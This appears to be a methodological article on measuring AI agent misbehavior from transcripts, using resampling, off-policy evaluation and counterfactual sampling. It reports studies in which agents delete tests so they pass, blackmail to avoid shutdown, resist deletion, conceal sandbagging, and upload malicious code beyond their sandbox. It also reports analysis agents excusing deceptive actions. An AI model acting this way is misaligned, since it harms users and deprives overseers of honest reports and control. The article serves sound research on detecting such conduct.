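The audit covers a single deployment, and its author works for a consultancy that sells reliability reviews, but the problem with units is general. Suppose an agent hands parts of each task to three helpers, and the harness saves one file for each helper and one for the main agent. If the agent deletes a test in 20 of 1,000 tasks, and each deletion appears in one file, then deletions appear in 2% of tasks but 0.5% of files. A company that compared two harnesses by counting files could mistake a difference in how they save transcripts for a difference in how the agents behave.

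### Errors by model graders

There are often too many transcripts to review without model graders, as in the OpenAI investigation. The graders there overlooked a large amount of data for one chart and invented differences between two datasets, among other errors. METR also found that GPT-5.6 Sol often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about. In one case, an agent used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to Hugging Face under an innocuous description, and the analysis agent's summary didn't make clear that this was deceptive. A second analysis agent reviewing the case suggested that the first might have overstated the concern, partly because the other agents on the board had approved the action.

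GPT-5.6 Sol was also the model behind about 5% of the agents in the incident. A reader of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* objected in a comment that this method would fail badly if models were scheming together. The investigators noticed no lies in the analysis but could not rule them out. An unrelated model would reduce this risk but might make many of the same ordinary mistakes.

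Researchers can measure a grader's errors by running it on transcripts with reliable labels. METR's *MALT* (2025) is a public dataset built for this purpose, with 10,919 labeled transcripts of agents working on software and research tasks. A grader, like a monitor, may do well on these transcripts but worse on new kinds of misbehavior, so someone also has to check its verdicts on the transcripts being studied.

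AISI built a tool called Transect to make such checks easier. It puts a run's events, any helper agents' activity and a judge model's labels on one timeline, and a reviewer can trace each label back to the turns behind it. *Transect* (Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues, 2026) demonstrcates the tool on an AI research task that produced almost 13 million tokens. The timeline showed agents spending their effort on operations and on writing a manuscript, with little sign that they spent a sustained period forming hypotheses.

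Pilditch and colleagues are also concerned about how much freedom analysts have when they use a model to interpret transcripts. In the OpenAI investigation, for example, the search the team relied on found clear interest in transcript tampering in at least 20% of agents, while earlier searches with looser criteria, which also counted some other kinds of tampering, had put the figure at around 50%. Transect stores the task description and the list of behaviors in a reusable file, so another team can see those choices and apply them again. AISI's *Transect* (2026) advises reviewers to examine how the automated analysis was produced as well as the passages it cites. Reviewers will probably find false alarms more easily than misses, because a passage the judge overlooked may have no label to trace.

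## Why does one recorded choice say so little about what the model would do?

Even if the transcript is accurate, the deletion could be something this agent does often or only rarely. How well the company can tell which depends on how it came to read this transcript.

### What one run rules out

Let p be the probability that a run of this task includes the deletion. If the company ran the agent once and saw a deletion, it can rule out values of p below 5% at 95% confidence, because a deletion would then have had less than a 5% chance of occurring. Any value from 5% to 100% remains possible.

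One recorded deletion is still some evidence about p, the probability that the model would make a deletion in that situation. A deletion is 19 times as likely if p is 95% as if p is 5%. But this reasoning holds only if nobody chose the run for its outcome, and people usually open a transcript because something went wrong.

If the company had 1,000 runs and someone pulled out a bad one, the company has learned only that at least one of the 1,000 contained a deletion. If p is the model's deletion rate per run, the probability of at least one deletion is 1 − (1 − p)^1000, which exceeds 5% for any p above about 0.005%, or one run in 20,000. The company also can no longer use the observation to tell a 5% deletion rate from a 95% one, since either would almost certainly produce at least one deletion in 1,000 runs.

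The transcript is the same in both cases, so anyone who presents a transcript as evidence about a model should also say how many runs they searched. If the company checked all 1,000 runs and found one deletion, its best estimate of p is 0.1%, and most of the evidence for that estimate comes from the other 999 runs.

Selecting an agent's best run can also make the agent look better than it is. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on business software, an Opus model and a Qwen model both scored 0.80 on their best run, but the Qwen model could not reliably reproduce its score.

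Even a few matching runs don't show that an agent always makes the same choice. Khatchadourian considers an agent that picks one option 90% of the time and another 10%. Three independent runs would all show the same choice in 73% of cases, and eight would in 43%. A company could easily see three clean runs from an agent that deletes the test one time in ten.

### Why the same input can give different outputs

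Most of the variation is deliberate. At each step, the model computes a score z for every possible next token, and the serving software draws one at random with probability proportional to exp(z/T), where T is the temperature. A low temperature concentrates the probability on the top-scoring tokens, and at temperature 0 the software picks the highest-scoring token.

The random draws come from a generator that produces the same sequence whenever it starts from the same number, called the seed. Fixing the seed would repeat the output exactly if the model's probabilities were also identical each time, but often they are not. Computers round the result of each addition, so the order in which numbers are added can change the total. For example, (0.1 + 10^20) − 10^20 gives 0, while 0.1 + (10^20 − 10^20) gives 0.1.

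*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Thinking Machines Lab, 2025) attributes changes in the order of additions mainly to other people's requests. A server processes many requests together in a batch, and its code splits up sums differently for different batch sizes, so one user's output can depend on how busy the server is. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) agrees that batch size matters but attributes more of the effect to the order in which parallel threads happen to run. Thinking Machines Lab rejects that explanation for ordinary text generation, because repeating the same matrix multiplication 1,000 times on one graphics chip gave identical results.

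These rounding differences are tiny, but they can decide a near tie. In one case Yuan and colleagues examined, the token "know" led "have" by 49.75% to 43.91% in one run, while in another "have" led "know" by 46.65% to 46.64%. Once the software picks a different token, the model generates everything afterwards from different preceding text.

Thinking Machines Lab asked a large Qwen model for 1,000 answers to the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" at temperature 0, and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 began with the same 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". All 1,000 answers were identical when the lab used code that adds numbers in the same order regardless of batch size. The fix slowed a test on a smaller model from 26 seconds to 42. It also doesn't carry over from one type of chip to another, a problem that *Accelerating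 the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) tries to solve. A company that uses a model through someone else's servers usually controls neither the batch size nor the chip.

Even if a model makes the same choice every time at temperature 0, that doesn't show how often it would make that choice at temperature 1. Suppose that, at the token that decides what it does, the model gives 40% probability to deleting the test and 60% to a fix. At temperature 0 it would never delete the test, but at temperature 1 it would delete it in about 40% of runs.

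### How much agents vary between runs

*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) reports the largest measurement, based on 60,000 runs with three open-weight models and two harnesses on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues. Each setup attempted the whole benchmark ten times, and its best and worst scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points.

Results on individual tasks varied far more than these totals. One setup solved 34.4% of tasks on an average attempt. Given five attempts at each task, it solved 52.9% at least once but only 15.5% every time. It therefore succeeded on some attempts and failed on others for about 37% of tasks, and a reader with one transcript of such a task would see only one of the two outcomes.

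Temperature 0 did not make the scores more stable, and it lowered DeepSWE-preview's success rate from 31.4% to 20.4% in one harness. In one example at temperature 0, two runs on a bug in the Django web framework matched for 93 tokens. One then continued with "Let me search for the Paginator class" and the other with "Let me check the Django source code." The first run searched a single file and put its change in the wrong place, while the second searched a whole directory and fixed the bug.

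Yagubyan (2026), in *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, ran six models ten times on each of 19 office tasks, with simulated tools that always returned the same result for the same request. On a similarity scale where 1 means identical, the sequences of tool names scored 0.87 and the arguments 0.69. The differences in arguments mostly didn't reduce the agents' success. They may matter more for safety, because an agent can use the same tool to run a test or delete it. Sixty percent of divergences began in the first two steps, but this may not apply to longer runs, since even hard tasks took only about three calls.

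Newer models still have this problem. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, running each model five times per task, at temperature 0 where the provider allowed it. The paper scored consistency on each task as (2q − 1)², where q is the share of runs that succeeded. An agent that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, and one that succeeds in three runs out of five scores 0.04. Consistency was low for all the models, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. The agents tended to choose similar kinds of action in each run but in a different order.

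Some models behave more consistently on some tasks. In *Autonomous Data Processing using Meta-Agents* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the same outcome in all three runs on 93% of tasks, compared with 78–79% for two other models. But Khatchadourian's arithmetic shows that three runs would miss much of the rarer variation. All these studies measured success or tool choice, and harmful actions could vary more or less than either.

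### Why the rest of the log favors the old model

The company may also be tempted to judge a new model by walking it through an old transcript and scoring how well its actions fit.

In the example, the recorded result of step 12 shows that the deletion succeeded. The next test report shows every remaining test passing, and the user might then write "Great, let's release it." These messages all depend on the old model's choice. If the new model edits the source code at step 12 instead, they no longer fit, and an evaluator who supplies them anyway gives the new model a history that contradicts its own action. The messages would still fit if the new model also deleted the test, so models score better if they act like the old one, even when the old one acted badly. Deployment simulation avoids this problem by scoring only the new model's first response after a recorded prefix.

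Bottou, Peters and colleagues (2012), in *Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems*, explain when replaying old data is valid. An engineer can test a new image classifier on old images because its guesses change neither the images nor the correct labels. More generally, replay is valid only if the engineer knows how every step between the changed component and the measured outcome works. For an agent, those steps include how users and tools react to actions that the old model never took.

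Comparing the old model's logs with another model's can mislead for a different reason, which Bottou and colleagues illustrate with two treatments for kidney stones. Surgery succeeded in 78% of cases and a less invasive treatment in 83%. Yet surgery did better on both small stones (93% against 87%) and large ones (73% against 69%). Doctors had given the less invasive treatment mostly to patients with small stones, which are easier to treat. Similarly, if developers give their hardest bugs to one model, its logs could contain more deleted tests even if it is less likely than the other to delete a test on any given bug.

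### Keeping only the choices that match

If the old system made its choices at random, a log can give an unbiased estimate of how well a new one would perform. *Unbiased Offline Evaluation of Contextual-bandit-based News Article Recommendation Algorithms* (Li, Chu and colleagues, 2010) tested a method for this on the Yahoo! front page, which featured one article from a pool of about 20. For some visitors, the site chose the article uniformly at random and logged whether the visitor clicked.

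To evaluate a new selection rule, the method checks which article the rule would have shown each visitor in the log. If it is the article the visitor actually saw, the method keeps the event and counts any click. Otherwise it discards the event. With K articles, each event has a 1/K chance of being kept, whoever the visitor was, so the kept events are a fair sample of all visitors. With 20 articles, a log of 40 million events leaves about 2 million. The estimated click rates were very close to those the site measured when it ran the rule live.

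The unmodified method fails when the logged choices were not uniformly random. Suppose the old model deletes the test in 5% of runs that reach step 12, and the new model would do so in 50%. If the company compares a fresh choice by the new model with each logged choice, both are deletions in 2.5% of cases and neither is a deletion in 47.5%. The method keeps only these matching cases, and deletions make up 5% of them (2.5 out of 50), which is the old model's rate.

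Longer runs are less likely to be usable, because the two models must agree at every step. If they agree at 90% of steps, independently, then only 12% of 20-step runs (0.9^20) and 0.5% of 50-step runs are usable. Even 90% is optimistic, since in Gonuguntla's experiment, a different model taking over partway through a run matched the recorded action only about a quarter of the time.

### Weighting the runs instead

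Importance sampling keeps every run and corrects the proportions. It weights each logged choice by the new model's probability of making it divided by the old model's. In the example, a deletion gets a weight of 0.50/0.05 = 10, and any other choice gets 0.50/0.95, about 0.53. If 1,000 logged runs contain 50 deletions, those count as 500, and the other 950 runs also count as 500. The estimated deletion rate is therefore 50%, which matches the new model's actual rate.

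For a whole run of T steps, the weight is a product:

w = [π_new(a_1 | h_1) / π_old(a_1 | h_1)] × … × [π_new(a_T | h_T) / π_old(a_T | h_T)]

The full probability of a run also includes a factor E for each tool result. If the tools and users still respond to a given action as they did before, these factors are the same for both models and cancel, so the company doesn't need to model its users and tools. Bottou and colleagues present this as the advantage of reweighting over replaying.

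Because each run's weight is a product of its per-step ratios, the weights become more uneven as runs get longer. After 20 steps, a run with a ratio of 1.2 at every step has a weight of about 38, while a run with a ratio of 0.8 at every step has a weight of about 0.012, so the first counts more than 3,000 times as much as the second. Most runs would mix high and low ratios. If each step's ratio is equally likely to be 1.2 or 0.8, then by the usual approximation 1,000 weighted runs of 20 steps are worth about 456 unweighted ones, which is tolerable. At 200 steps, the same 1,000 runs are worth less than one unweighted run.

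*Breaking the Curse of Horizon* (2018) gave this problem its name. *On the Statistical Complexity for Offline and Low-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Structures* (2025) notes that the variance can grow exponentially with the number of steps, even in very simple problems. It also notes that in large problems, no method can avoid needing an exponential amount of data without further assumptions.

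The company can partly address this by ignoring the later steps when it estimates how often the new model deletes the test at step 12. This reduces the weight in the first example from 38 to about 9. But Liu, Bacon and Brunskill (2019), in *Understanding the Curse of Horizon in Off-Policy Evaluation via Conditional Importance Sampling*, showed that dropping later ratios does not always reduce the variance. Another partial remedy, from *Breaking the Curse of Horizon*, replaces the product of ratios with a comparison of how often each policy visits each state. This is hard to apply to agents because their full histories almost never repeat.

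Bottou and colleagues discard runs with extreme weights and bound the resulting error. If the remaining weights average 0.7 across the log, runs like the discarded ones make up as much as 30% of the new model's behavior, and its true deletion rate could be up to 30 percentage points above the estimate. This trade-off is awkward for safety work because those are the runs in which the new model does things the old one rarely did.

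### What agent logs lack

Importance sampling needs the probability that the old model gave to each recorded action, but many logs contain only the text. *Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users* (2025) had to estimate these probabilities with a fitted model. It considered only the coach's choices of tool and style, and still did not claim an unbiased estimate for long conversations. A company that still has the old model can recompute the probabilities, but numerical differences between runs make them inexact. In the example from Yuan and colleagues, the probability of "know" was 49.75% in one run and 46.64% in the other, a ratio of 1.07 for a single token even though the model had not changed. The ratio for an action is the product of the ratios for its tokens, and an action may contain hundreds of them.

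The method also needs overlap: the old model must have had some chance of taking any action the new model might take. Suppose the new model sometimes writes code that recognizes the test and returns the expected answer, and the old model never did. The log then contains no such runs to weight, so the method can't estimate this behavior. Gonuguntla points out that this is normal for language models, because an action can be any text and the old model assigns almost no probability to most of what a new one would write. Grouping equivalent commands helps, but someone has to decide which differences don't matter.

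The company can easily meet both conditions by randomizing a simple choice itself. It could flip a coin before each run to decide whether to include the instruction "never delete a test", and log the result. Each run then has one random choice with a known probability of one half, however many steps follow. A direct comparison of the two groups shows how the instruction affected the old model, but the log still can't show how a new model would respond to it.

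*Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) trains a model of the environment on the logs and simulates the new agent's runs inside it, so it needs no importance weights. The accuracy of the estimate depends on how closely the simulation matches the real environment.

These methods all come from settings where nobody can run the new system before deciding whether to adopt it. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) notes that language models differ because generating new text is cheap and most of the expense is in grading it. A company with access to the model can give it the first eleven steps and see what it does next, repeating this for as many answers as the company can afford to grade.

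## What does resampling from one point show about a decision?

To resample the deletion, the company cuts the transcript after step 11 and has the model generate the next output many times from h_12, the history up to that point. Each output is a new draw from π(a | h_12).

### The estimate and its interval

The company draws N outputs and has a person or another model classify each one. Any output that removes the test without fixing the bug counts as a deletion. If 8 of 100 outputs are deletions, the estimated rate is 8%, with a 95% interval from about 4% to 15% (Wilson method). The company leaves the recorded deletion out of this count because it picked the prefix knowing that a deletion came next.

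If none of the 100 outputs is a deletion, the rate could still be as high as about 3%, since a model with a 3% rate would produce 100 outputs without a deletion about one time in twenty. For N samples with no deletions, the upper limit is roughly 3/N. The same limit applies to live reruns, but resampling requires only one model output per sample instead of a whole run.

The model version, temperature, tool definitions and message format all have to match the original run, or the draws come from a different distribution. The count also covers only what happens at step 12. If the agent opens another file first and deletes the test at step 13, that draw counts as harmless. The company has to continue each branch past step 12 to catch such cases, which requires a working copy of the repository.

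### A rate belongs to its prefix

The 8% applies only to h_12, and more draws from that history only make the estimate more precise. Suppose the model deletes the test 40% of the time in half of the histories in K and never in the other half, so its average rate is 20%. A thousand draws from one history would give either about 40% or zero, with a narrow interval that excludes 20% either way. One draw from each of a thousand randomly chosen histories would give about 20%.

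The company's prefix is also atypical. The company opened this transcript because it contained a deletion, and histories that often lead to deletions are overrepresented among such transcripts. The deletion rate at h_12 is therefore probably higher than the average over K.

Resampling can still correct a misleading impression from a single run. In 2026, Anthropic investigated four incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems during hacking exercises. The prompts ruled out internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. One internal research model realized partway through that its target was real and stopped. When Anthropic resampled from the transcript, the model continued the attack on most other branches, so it may have stopped by chance in the original run.

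In another of the incidents, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for Python software. Anthropic resampled five turns from each of two earlier points. From action 58, when the model was still exploring the network, it acted outside its sandbox in roughly 74–89% of branches, depending on what evidence the researchers showed it. From action 67, when it was about to commit to the upload, it did so in about 45%. The second result suggests that a step the model took in the real run had close to an even chance of happening. Neither result is the rate at which Mythos 5 acts this way in general.

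Misbehavior in a prefix can make further misbehavior more likely. Anthropic inserted a reminder of which systems were in scope at points near the model's harmful actions. When the reminder came last in the context, Mythos 5 stopped at once in 90% of branches. When three of the model's own turns followed the reminder, it stopped in only 40%. Anthropic suspects that the model continued its harmful actions partly because it was already taking them, and warns that resampled misbehavior may partly reflect the harmful steps in the prefix. This is less of a concern in the running example, because h_12 contains eleven ordinary steps. It would matter if the company cut the transcript after the deletion and counted how often the agent then lied about it.

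### Moving the cut point

The company can resample from several points to find out when the run became likely to go wrong. Let D(h) be the probability that a run continued from history h includes a deletion. D(h_1) is the rate for live reruns, and D is 100% once the agent has deleted the test. Suppose D stays at 2% until step 7, where the agent writes that the failing test is probably outdated, and is then about 10% until step 12. Step 7 made the deletion five times as likely, but most of the rise, from 10% to 100%, came from one unlucky draw at step 12. If D had already been 90% before step 12, the company would have to look for the cause earlier in the run.

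Differences between cut points are harder to measure than single rates. With 100 continuations at each point, the gap between 2% and 10% is about 2.4 standard errors. That might be convincing if the two points were chosen in advance, but less so if they were picked because they showed the biggest jump among eleven steps.

Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, did this for ordinary failures, measuring the probability of success instead of misbehavior. They took 47 failed runs by a coding agent based on Qwen3.6-27B, all on tasks that the agent solved in two to six of eight attempts. For each run, they restored the agent's working environment at many points and let it continue. They began with 8 continuations from each of several widely spaced points, then searched between neighboring points where the success rate fell by at least 25 percentage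 points. On either side of the largest drop, they raised the count to 32. Each run took an average of 331 continuations.

In 17 of the 47 runs, at least half of the total loss in the chance of success came in a single drop, while in the other 30 the chance fell over several steps. The largest drop came early, typically 28% of the way through, and in 35 runs it came no later than the agent's first edit. The step where it happened usually looked harmless. In one run, a file search at step 6 led the agent to the wrong part of the code, and successes fell from 9 of 32 continuations to none.

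People who only read the transcript would probably look in the wrong place. Shen and colleagues asked four language models to mark the first mistake in each run, and only 7 of their 188 answers fell on the step with the largest drop in success rate. That comparison is a little unfair, because the resampling procedure found the exact step in only 28% of simulated repetitions. A more direct test compared success rates just before and just after 95 of the marked steps, and found no drop at 64 of them. With as few as 16 continuations on each side, the test would have missed some small drops, but only four steps showed a drop of 20 points or more.

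A further check supports the curves. In 30 of the runs, the curves showed a point where starting over should beat continuing. When Shen and colleagues restarted the agent at that point with the remaining step budget, it succeeded 39% of the time, compared with an estimated 26% for continuing.

### Cutting inside the reasoning

Many models write out reasoning before they act, and a researcher can also resample from a point partway through that reasoning. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) did this with reasoning on problems such as competition mathematics and found that steps with a large effect on the answer are fairly rare. Model judges that tried to identify these steps from the text alone did far worse than the limit set by noise in the measurements.

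The result also depends on where the transcript is cut. Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, tracked the probability of the final answer after each reasoning step. It often jumped to a high value in a single step, well before the reasoning ended, and stayed there. If the company cuts the transcript after such a jump, it will measure a rate close to 0% or 100% and learn little about how the model made the decision.

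*Thought Branches*, by Macar and colleagues, is the most detailed study of this kind on a safety question. It uses a blackmail scenario adapted from earlier research at Anthropic. The model plays Alex, an AI assistant that reads and answers email at a fictional firm. The inbox shows that Kyle Johnson, the new chief technology officer, will wipe Alex at 5 p.m., and that Johnson is having an affair. The session begins at 4:53, and nobody else can stop the wipe in time.

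Macar and colleagues ran four open-weight reasoning models (two from the Qwen family, a version of Llama, and DeepSeek R1) and collected 20 reasoning traces from each that ended in blackmail. They cut each trace at every sentence and generated 100 continuations from each cut. A judge model sorted the final responses into six categories, from explicit blackmail through whistleblowing to acceptance of the wipe. It also labeled each sentence by its function, such as assessing the situation, identifying leverage over Johnson, making a plan, or stating a wish to survive.

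Their measure of a sentence's importance compares outcomes with and without it. Let S be the original sentence and T the sentence the model writes in its place when it resamples from just before S. Then

importance(S) = D_KL[ p(outcome | T differs from S) ‖ p(outcome | S) ]

D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ P(x) · ln(P(x)/Q(x)), which is zero when the distributions P and Q are the same and grows as they differ more. If a model blackmails in 60% of continuations with the sentence and 50% without it, the divergence is about 0.02, counting only whether it blackmails. *Thought Anchors* (2025) introduced the condition that T must differ from S, because replacing a sentence with one that means the same thing reveals little about whether the original mattered. Macar and colleagues treated two sentences as different if their score for similarity in meaning was below the median.

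### Why a deleted idea comes back

Replacing one sentence often doesn't remove the idea it expressed. If the model doesn't write "Kyle is having an affair, which gives me leverage" at sentence 10, it may well write something similar at sentence 14, because the emails that suggested it are still in the prompt. The outcome then hardly changes, and the idea looks unimportant even if the blackmail depended on it.

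Macar and colleagues therefore remove the idea repeatedly. They resample from the sentence, find the closest match in the new text, and resample from there if it is close enough. An idea's resilience is the number of rounds in which it reappears. A second importance score uses only continuations in which the idea never reappears.

The first score was roughly the same for every kind of sentence, but the second differed between kinds. Self-preservation sentences, such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations", disappeared after about one to four rounds, and removing them changed the outcomes by a divergence of only 0.001 to 0.003. Plan-making sentences scored higher.

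When two outcomes each have a probability near 50%, a divergence of 0.001 to 0.003 corresponds to a change of about 2 to 4 percentage points. Two sets of 100 draws from the same distribution would often differ by more than that, so the result is best read as no detectable effect.

The higher score for plans is probably due in part to which continuations the score counts. If the removed sentence is a plan to threaten Johnson, the second score keeps only continuations in which the model never writes such a plan again. In most of those, the model probably decided to do something else. Self-preservation sentences are easier to remove, so this is less of a problem for them.

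### Resampled and handwritten edits

A researcher could also test the influence of an idea by writing a sentence about it into the model's reasoning. Macar and colleagues compared this with letting the model supply the sentence. They chose six kinds of sentence that might discourage blackmail, including expressions of doubt and ethical concerns. The off-policy sentences were handwritten or taken from another model or from a different trace by the same model. To get on-policy sentences, they sampled many possible next sentences from the model at the point of insertion and kept those with the intended meaning.

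The off-policy sentences changed the blackmail rate very little on average. The resampled ones had larger and more consistent effects, and some eliminated blackmail. The off-policy sentences were also more likely to have no visible effect on the text that followed (24–28% of them, compared with 11% of the resampled ones).

A resampled sentence is usually more specific than a handwritten one, which may explain part of the difference. After the speculation that Jessica, the woman Johnson is seeing, might have his passcode, one model wrote "However, that's speculative", which responds directly to the previous thought, whereas a borrowed "But I'm not sure" could refer to anything. The pattern didn't hold on mathematics problems, where models ignored 32% of resampled sentences and 9% of handwritten ones.

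If a handwritten edit has little effect on the agent's behavior, that is poor evidence that the idea in the edit doesn't matter. If the company writes "deleting tests is wrong" into the agent's reasoning before step 12 and the agent deletes the test anyway, the agent might have stopped if it had reached the same thought by itself. Whether models recognize such insertions as foreign is a separate question.

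### Did self-preservation drive the blackmail?

Macar and colleagues conclude that the self-preservation sentences look more like after-the-fact rationalizations than causes. They call this a null finding and don't claim to have settled whether the models were trying to preserve themselves.

The experiment supports a narrower claim, that writing a sentence about survival made little difference to what these models did next. The labeling rule strengthens this claim because it counted a plan that emphasized survival as a self-preservation sentence. Inserting extra self-preservation sentences, whether handwritten or resampled, also had almost no effect.

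But the emails about the wipe stayed in the prompt throughout, so any effect they had on the model that didn't depend on a sentence about survival was still present in every branch. Macar and colleagues reply that a model usually has to write out its goals to reason about a complicated situation, so a motive that mattered should appear in the text and have an effect there.

Another experiment in the same paper weakens that reply. A DeepSeek model answered multiple-choice questions with a hint in the prompt, such as a remark that a professor favored answer B. Macar and colleagues selected reasoning that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They moved longer and longer portions of it into a prompt with no hint and sampled 100 answers each time. The more of the reasoning they moved, the more often the model gave the hinted answer, usually with no sudden jump at any one sentence.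 The hint influenced the whole chain of reasoning without appearing in it, and the prospect of a wipe could do the same.

Evidence from inside a model also supports this. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026) identifies patterns of internal activity in Claude Sonnet 4.5 that correspond to emotion words. In tests that included this blackmail scenario, an early version of the model blackmailed 22% of the time. Strengthening the "desperate" pattern raised that rate, and strengthening the "calm" pattern lowered it. The "desperate" pattern also made the model cheat more on impossible coding tasks, sometimes while its written reasoning stayed composed. Desperation isn't the same as a wish to survive, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 isn't one of the four models in *Thought Branches*. But the experiments show that an internal state can make a model more likely to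 blackmail or cheat, and that this influence may not be visible in the text.

Researchers can also change the situation instead of the reasoning. *SurvAIval* (2026) tested agents on tasks that threatened them. Self-preserving behavior blocked the intended outcome in 24% of episodes when the task was to delete the agent, and in 12% when the task was only to restrict it. The difference fits the idea that the threat to the agent mattered, but an agent might also resist deletion because it is harder to undo.

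A 2026 study by Aditya and Gerson allows a direct comparison of the two approaches. They gave DeepSeek R1 a mathematics test and asked it to report anything suspicious. In a note left in a file, what was supposedly an earlier instance of R1 explained that it had made the questions too easy so that nobody could properly assess the model for use in autonomous weapons. R1 concealed the tampering in 46.9% of runs. In its reasoning, it often argued that it should act consistently with the earlier instance.

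When Aditya and Gerson repeatedly resampled to remove sentences about the earlier instance's identity, concealment fell by 14 points, to 33.0%. When they left the reasoning alone and instead attributed the tampering to a whistleblowing developer, it fell by about 40 points, to 7.4%. Removing the sentences about the tamperer's identity therefore had a much smaller effect than changing the identity itself. Some of the gap may come from other differences between a developer and an earlier instance. R1 was about equally likely to doubt the note in both versions, so greater doubt in one version doesn't explain the gap.

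Removing sentences can therefore greatly understate the effect of what they describe. This makes the blackmail result weak evidence against self-preservation, and changing the emails about the wipe would be a stronger test. Resampling may also find nothing useful. Aditya and Gerson briefly tried resampling the reasoning in another of their scenarios, in which the model Kimi K2.5 exposed its employer's surveillance work, and got no promising results.

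### What would have happened in this run?

Suppose the company resamples step 12 and finds a deletion rate of 8% without the instruction "never delete a test" and 2% with it. This shows that the instruction tends to reduce deletions after this prefix, but not whether it would have prevented the original deletion, because every new output uses new random numbers.

*Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes two kinds of causal question. Resampling with a changed prompt is an intervention. A counterfactual is how a particular run would have gone with the changed prompt if the random draws in sampling had stayed the same.

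The Gumbel-max trick is a way of sampling that lets researchers hold the randomness fixed. For each possible next token v, the software takes the model's score z_v, adds a random number g_v from the Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve, and picks the token with the highest total. This gives each token exactly the probability it would have under ordinary sampling. All the randomness is in the numbers g_v, so an engineer who has stored them can change the prompt, recompute the scores and add the same numbers again. *Gumbel Machine* (2026) uses this to generate a version of a student's writing that would earn a different grade but otherwise stays close to the original.

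The probability that a recorded run would have made the same choice under a new prompt can differ a lot from the resampled rate. If we treat step 12 as a single choice between deleting the test and keeping it, the model deletes it under the old prompt when the random numbers favor deletion strongly enough, which happens 8% of the time. Under the new prompt, they have to favor deletion more strongly, which happens 2% of the time. Every draw that leads to deletion under the new prompt would therefore also have led to deletion under the old one. Since the recorded run deleted the test, the probability that it would have done so despite the instruction is 2/8, or 25%.

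The fall from 8% to 2% is the figure the company needs to decide whether to adopt the instruction. The 25% matters for judging whether the missing instruction caused this deletion.

That second figure depends on how the software turns random numbers into tokens. Suppose a program draws a number between 0 and 1 and deletes the test if the number is below 0.08 under the old prompt, or above 0.98 under the new one. The deletion rates are still 8% and 2%, but no number leads to a deletion under both prompts, so the new instruction would certainly have prevented this deletion. Resampling could not distinguish this program from one that uses the Gumbel method, however many samples were drawn. Ravfogel and colleagues make the same general point, and defend the Gumbel method partly because it has long been used in models of human choice. The 25% is an assumption unless the company's software really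 did use that method and kept the random numbers, in which case it is a fact about the system.

When nobody has stored the random numbers used in sampling, Ravfogel and colleagues can infer plausible ones by drawing values under which each recorded token would have been chosen. They used this method to study an edit to GPT2-XL, an older language model, meant to move the Louvre from Paris to Rome. In sentences that had originally placed the museum in Paris, 54.6% of the counterfactual versions placed it in Rome and the rest still mentioned Paris. Other details also changed, because small differences build up quickly once one token differs. An agent's run is far longer than a sentence, so sharing random numbers would probably keep two versions of it alike only briefly after they diverge.

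Conditions in an agent's environment also vary by chance, such as how busy a server is. Farzaneh, D'Oro and Simeone (2026), in *Should I Have Expressed a Different Intent?*, extended the method to a small agent that configures a simulated mobile network and reports on the result. They reused the model's stored random numbers and estimated the network's hidden conditions from the recorded run, then predicted what would have happened if the operator had made a different request. Over 100 test cases, their average error for network speed was 0.15, compared with 0.28 when they reran the whole system with the new request and fresh randomness. Their agent takes only one configuration action per episode, and they had a good simulator of its environment. To do the same for a coding agent, a company would have to reproduce the chance conditions affecting every command after the change.

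## How can an agent continue once it leaves the recorded path?

Suppose the company resamples step 12, and this time the model edits the source code and then asks to run the tests. The transcript has one test report from before step 12 and one from after it, but neither covers the code with this edit. If the agent received the earlier report, it would see a failure even if its fix was correct. The later report comes from a repository with the failing test removed, so the agent would see no sign of the bug even if its edit did nothing.

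To continue the branch, the company needs to sample a tool result o from E(o | h, a), the distribution of results given h and a. The original agent never took action a, so the record has no result for it.

Agents leave the recorded path even when nothing has changed. In one of Khatchadourian's setups, three runs of the same agent on the same data problem used the same set of tools in only 56% of cases. In the other 44%, at least one run called a tool that another run never used, so a recording of that other run would contain no result for it. In one case, the agent asked a human for help in the first run but not in the other two.

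An engineer can respond to a missing result in four ways.

| Response | What the agent receives | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Stop the replay | Nothing further | Loses every branch that departs from the record |
| Serve the nearest recorded result | The stored result of a similar call | The result may be false in the new state |
| Restore the real environment | The real output of its command, run in a copy of the original state | The copy must include everything the command depends on |
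| Simulate the tool | A result that a language model invents | The result may be plausible but wrong |

Chronicle, the replay tool described earlier, stops when it runs out of recorded results. That works for a regression test, but a behavioral study that stopped there would keep only the branches that resemble the original run.

Serving a recorded result is safe when the result depends only on the request, as with a web page that never changes. It is unsafe for a command such as "run the tests", because an edit may change the result without changing the command. Khatchadourian warns that a fixed list of responses is not enough once the agent makes different calls, and that the experimenter needs an explicit rule for calls that match nothing in the record.

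### Restoring the environment

The most reliable option is to put the files and tools back as they were and actually run the new command. This requires a forkable environment. *Counterfactual Rollout Replay* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) defines an environment as forkable if an engineer can save and restore its state so that any fixed sequence of actions, up to a given length, has the same distribution of outcomes as from the original state.

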